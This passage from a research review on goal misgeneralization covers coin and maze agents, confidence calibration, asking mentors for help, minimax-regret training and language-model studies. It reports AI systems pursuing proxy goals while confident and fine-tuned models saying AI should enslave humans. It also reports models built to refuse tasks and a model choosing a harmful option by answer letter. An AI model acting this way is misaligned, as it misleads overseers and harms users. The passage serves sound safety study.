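Suppose instead that the coin is somewhere else in 2% of the training levels and in all the deployment levels. Those training levels get a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, and the others get zero. Retraining with these weights would very probably produce an agent that looks for the coin. But designers can compute the weights only if they know that the coin will move, and in that case they could generate more levels of that kind.

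### The state of calibration

The 2016 section also called for systems that can detect when they are performing badly, which has proved difficult even for ordinary errors. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Ovadia and colleagues with showing that calibration worsens under distributional shift even when accuracy partly holds up. Later work found that larger models with more training data tend to be better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

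The usual way to correct a model's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on familiar data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models that classify images of the Earth's surface. Under heavy artificial cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging several models helped somewhat. An output layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but no method fully solved the problem.

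Language models have the same weakness. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) identifies overconfidence as their main calibration failure outside the training distribution. *CALIBER* (2026) made progress by training models on mathematics problems to give better confidence estimates. Calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though it was still imperfect. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method based on agreement between answers had an average calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the problems changed, compared with 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities.

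All of this work concerns whether an answer is correct. An agent's confidence applies to its actions, and it can stay high while the agent pursues the wrong goal. Suppose an agent has learned to run right and reaches open ground, with the coin on a ledge behind it. It may give "move right" a probability of 0.97, as it did in thousands of similar places in training. That probability depends on how clearly the screen shows the way to the right-hand end, so an oddly shaped pit might lower it, but the coin's position has almost no effect.

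Strictly speaking, this agent is miscalibrated, because 97% is a poor estimate of the chance that moving right is correct. The 2016 requirement therefore covers this case, but designers cannot detect the problem from the agent's own uncertainty.

### Asking a mentor

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) directly tested the 2016 proposal that an agent ask for help. They trained one agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. Then they put the first agent in levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

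The researchers tried five rules for when to ask for help, all based on the agent's probabilities for its possible actions. Under one rule, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action was unusually low compared with training. They ran each rule on 1,000 random seeds and compared how often the agent got the coin at each frequency of asking. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

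But the agent asked for advice mostly at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what differed from training.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. It learns a small sphere that encloses numerical summaries of the training screens, and treats a new screen as more anomalous the further its summary lies from the centre. The detector barely improved on the five earlier rules when it used raw images, but did better with summaries from the agent's own network. The coin takes up few pixels, and every new level also has new terrain, monsters and backgrounds. A detector without information about the reward has no basis for treating the coin's position as more important than any of these.

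Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, worked as well as the detector and better than the five rules based on action probabilities. Random requests come throughout the level, so the expert often has a chance to steer the agent towards the coin before the agent has gone past it. The benefit of asking for help in this experiment therefore came largely from having a competent expert make some of the moves, and is weak evidence that the agent could detect its own mistakes.

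To see how much better a rule could do, the researchers trained two more systems to decide when to ask for help, using the test levels with the expert available, an opportunity designers would not normally have. The system that saw the screen asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the first agent's internal summary of the screen, and asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where there was often a coin. Both systems did better than the expert playing alone.

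Trinh and colleagues suspect that the first agent's network does not represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that their own agent missed a visible coin a little less often than an invisible one. But if the network contains almost no information about the coin, no rule based on that network can detect that the coin is in the wrong place.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, broadened the test to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. It compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand over control. No method was the best in more than three environments, and handing over at random often beat more sophisticated methods. Systems trained in the test conditions did better in 15 of the 19 environments when given the raw observations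 than when given only the agent's internal signals. Many of the environments became harder in the test, so the results are better evidence about lost skill than about wrong goals. They suggest that detecting incompetence from an agent's internal signals is also difficult.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging theoretical result. They designed an algorithm for an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer in similar situations, and proved that both the agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, even if some mistakes are permanent. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million. But the agent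 must be able to tell which situations are similar. If its measure of similarity ignored the coin, it would treat a level with the coin in the middle as familiar and have no reason to ask.

The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planning agents that propose targets and use a learned estimator to reject any they can't reach. It argues that this reduces goal misgeneralization as well as incompetence. This check could stop an agent from chasing something impossible to reach, like the keys displayed in the corner of the screen in Keys and Chests. But it would not stop the agent in the coin game from heading for the right-hand end, which it can easily reach.

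### Keeping every rule that fits

Shah and colleagues propose keeping every rule that fits the training data and deferring to people when the rules disagree. This extends the 2016 idea of comparing several copies of a network.

In the flight-booking example, asking for clarification would prevent the worst mistake. One set of weights that fits Alice's choices favours cheap flights and another favours expensive ones, so the assistant would ask before choosing between two direct flights at different prices.

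But it would also ask about much more. The weights [1, 1, 5], which reward high prices, stops and night flights, also give Alice's pick the highest score both times. An assistant that acts only when all the weights that fit her choices agree would therefore have to ask whether she prefers a direct flight to an otherwise identical one with a stop. With only two choices to learn from, it could do little without asking except repeat the kind of trade-off she has already made.

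Shah and colleagues recognise this drawback of caution. The alternative is to give each rule a probability and act on the weighted average, but the result then depends heavily on the probabilities designers choose at the start. If they assume hardly anyone likes paying more, the assistant books the cheap flight without asking. That is fine for Alice, but the decision came from the designers' assumption, not from her choices.

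Nobody can list every rule that a large network might learn, so in practice designers would train perhaps ten copies. These would show the rules that training tends to find, which may not include the intended one. In the coin game, copies trained from different random seeds all ran right, so they would agree and the system would not ask for help. The 2016 idea of inferring accuracy from agreement would also fail, because it assumes independent mistakes. Copies might be more useful in the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where about half the agents preferred a red line and half a green one.

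### Varying the training levels

Varied training has the best experimental record of the 2016 remedies. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. As in the original experiment, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost the same reward in the test whether or not the coin was visible. When they instead placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

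The cheese maze needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents found cheese elsewhere more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that when the region is small, a mouse can do well by going to the corner first and then looking for the cheese, so training does little to discourage the proxy.

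In these experiments, the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues consider the main difficulty to be that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. Designers often fail to do this even for image classifiers, as with the skin-lesion system that learned to look for rulers. For systems that act in the wider world, Shah and colleagues give examples of background conditions that might never vary in the training data, such as the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap, clean water.

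Some omissions in training are hard to recognise. In Monster Gridworld, the designers would have had to realise that episode length mattered. For the agent that followed a bad partner, the team that built it suggested training with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to follow, a remedy that seems obvious once someone has tried a bad partner.

Better predictions of what agents learn might help designers decide what to vary first. Brown and Young found that a cross shape had the strongest influence on their maze agents' later choices and the colour black the weakest. Training on one feature could also make an agent more or less attracted to another. A designer who varied only the features of the goal object could miss such effects. Their model predicts what agents learn, but only for objects with a few shapes and colours in small mazes.

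### Training for the worst level

Designers may not need to know which feature to vary if a program can find the troublesome levels for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this possibility in 2025. Their method uses regret, which is the difference between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that the agent's policy gets. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$,

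$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. Ordinary training looks for the highest average return over the training levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible.

Two imaginary mice run through two kinds of maze. The first always runs to the corner, and the second looks for the cheese but is a little clumsy.

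| | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Return of the corner mouse | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Regret of the corner mouse | 0 | 0.70 |
| Return of the cheese mouse | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Regret of the cheese mouse | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, the corner mouse has an average return of

$$0.99 \times 0.90 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.892$$

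and the cheese mouse has an average of 0.869. Ordinary training therefore prefers the mouse with the wrong goal. Minimax-regret training compares the largest regrets, 0.70 and 0.03, and prefers the cheese mouse. How rare the second kind of maze is makes no difference.

Low return alone would be a poor guide to which levels matter. If walls enclose the cheese, every mouse gets zero return, and a program selecting mazes for low return would keep choosing such mazes even though no mouse can learn anything from them. Regret in an impossible maze is also zero, so a program selecting for high regret would not choose it.

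Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimax-regret training prevents goal misgeneralization under certain conditions. A perfect policy has no regret in any level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that, then

$$G(\pi;\theta) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every level } \theta$$

An average of numbers that are all at most $\varepsilon$ is also at most $\varepsilon$, so the policy's return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mixture of levels it encounters. Ordinary training does not guarantee this.

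The theorem does not require designers to identify the proxy, but it has other conditions. The levels available in training must include those that occur in deployment. The reward must be correct in unusual levels as well as typical ones. The agent must see the whole level, though a weaker guarantee holds if it sees only part. Finally, the training process must find the level with the highest regret, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the search falls short.

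In the experiments, a second program, the adversary, chose the training levels. One version stored levels with high estimated regret and made the agent play them again. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also made small changes to stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both in their three grid mazes. They varied the share of levels in which the proxy and the real goal conflict from one in ten to one in 100,000.

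In the corner-cheese game, ordinary training needed rare mazes to make up about 10% of the training data, but every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The adversary found the rare mazes and made the agent play them much more often. In effect, it reweighted the training data as the 2016 section had proposed, but without any information about deployment. When regret was calculated exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

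Exact calculations were possible only because a program could solve each small maze. Otherwise, the researchers estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used these estimates. When chests are rare, an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, so the estimate is too low and the adversary fails to select the levels that matter.

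The methods also failed when the cheese was always in the corner and the adversary's edits couldn't move it. An adversary that could move the cheese prevented the failure, even though the cheese was otherwise always in the corner. Designers therefore need to build a simulator in which the cheese can be elsewhere, but they don't need to predict that a mouse will mistake the corner for the goal. This is easier than listing every proxy, but it would have helped the scheduler's designers only if their simulator could produce a pandemic.

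### When better planning makes things worse

Most of the 2016 remedies aim to improve predictions in unfamiliar conditions. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why this could backfire in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, and a reward model predicts the reward in a state, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$. The agent uses these models to compare possible courses of action and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.

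A better transition model would probably reduce incompetence, but if the reward model is biased, the agent would also get better at reaching the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse's reward model values the corner instead of the cheese. With a poor transition model, the mouse goes straight to the corner in half of the mazes and wanders in the other half. It finds the cheese in 4% of the mazes where it goes straight to the corner and 20% of those where it wanders, or 12% of all the mazes. With a perfect transition model, it always goes straight to the corner, so it finds the cheese in only 4% of the mazes.

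Ngo and colleagues support this with argument rather than experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take the concern seriously but are more hopeful about their own method, because a more capable system should also make a better adversary. The search for levels that expose a wrong goal could then improve along with the agent.

### Evidence from language models

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the most striking recent failure of generalization in language models, though it is probably not goal misgeneralization. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time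 on a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

The same answers did not have this effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the content of the code alone does not explain it. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to imply.

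Goal misgeneralization requires correct training feedback, and here the training answers were harmful to the users who supposedly asked for them. Even if the feedback counts as correct because the experimenters wanted insecure code, the model did not competently pursue some other goal. Betley and colleagues describe its behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they explicitly distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses both under "unintended misgeneralization", a reasonable broad category that includes two different failures.

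The pattern of bad behaviour also differs. In the coin game, the agent behaves well on levels like those in training and badly on others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse in models fine-tuned on harmful data. The closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more malicious the answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. This looks more like bad training spreading to nearby questions than like good behaviour in training breaking down elsewhere.

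The language models that Barzdukas and colleagues built to fail are a mixed case of goal misgeneralization, because the reward was correct but the researchers had deliberately introduced the refusals. Even so, one of their experiments suggests that varied training can fail. They constructed a model with six types of task and trained it with a correct reward on three, and it learned to refuse the other three. Training on several types of task did not help, because the model could still distinguish those tasks from the rest.

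The multiple-choice experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which the right answer was always A during training, best fits the definition of goal misgeneralization. Every reward was correct, and some models picked A even though they could still do the mathematics. The main reason to doubt the fit is that picking A takes no skill.

To test how far the habit extended, Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between a harmful option and honest work. The version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on questions whose answer was always A chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, and in none when it was option B. The original model almost never chose it in either position. The test used only one question, but swapping the options shows that the trained model chose by letter and had no preference for harm.

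Mishra and colleagues then tried varied training, with 200 more steps on problems whose correct answers were in random positions. The rate of correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer fell from 19% to zero in Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 29% to 18% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the 50-question test of other subjects, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B training runs still picked A about 84% of the time, and two runs of Llama 3.2-3B picked it 76% and 72% of the time. A designer who tested a retrained model only on mathematics could easily miss what remained of the habit.
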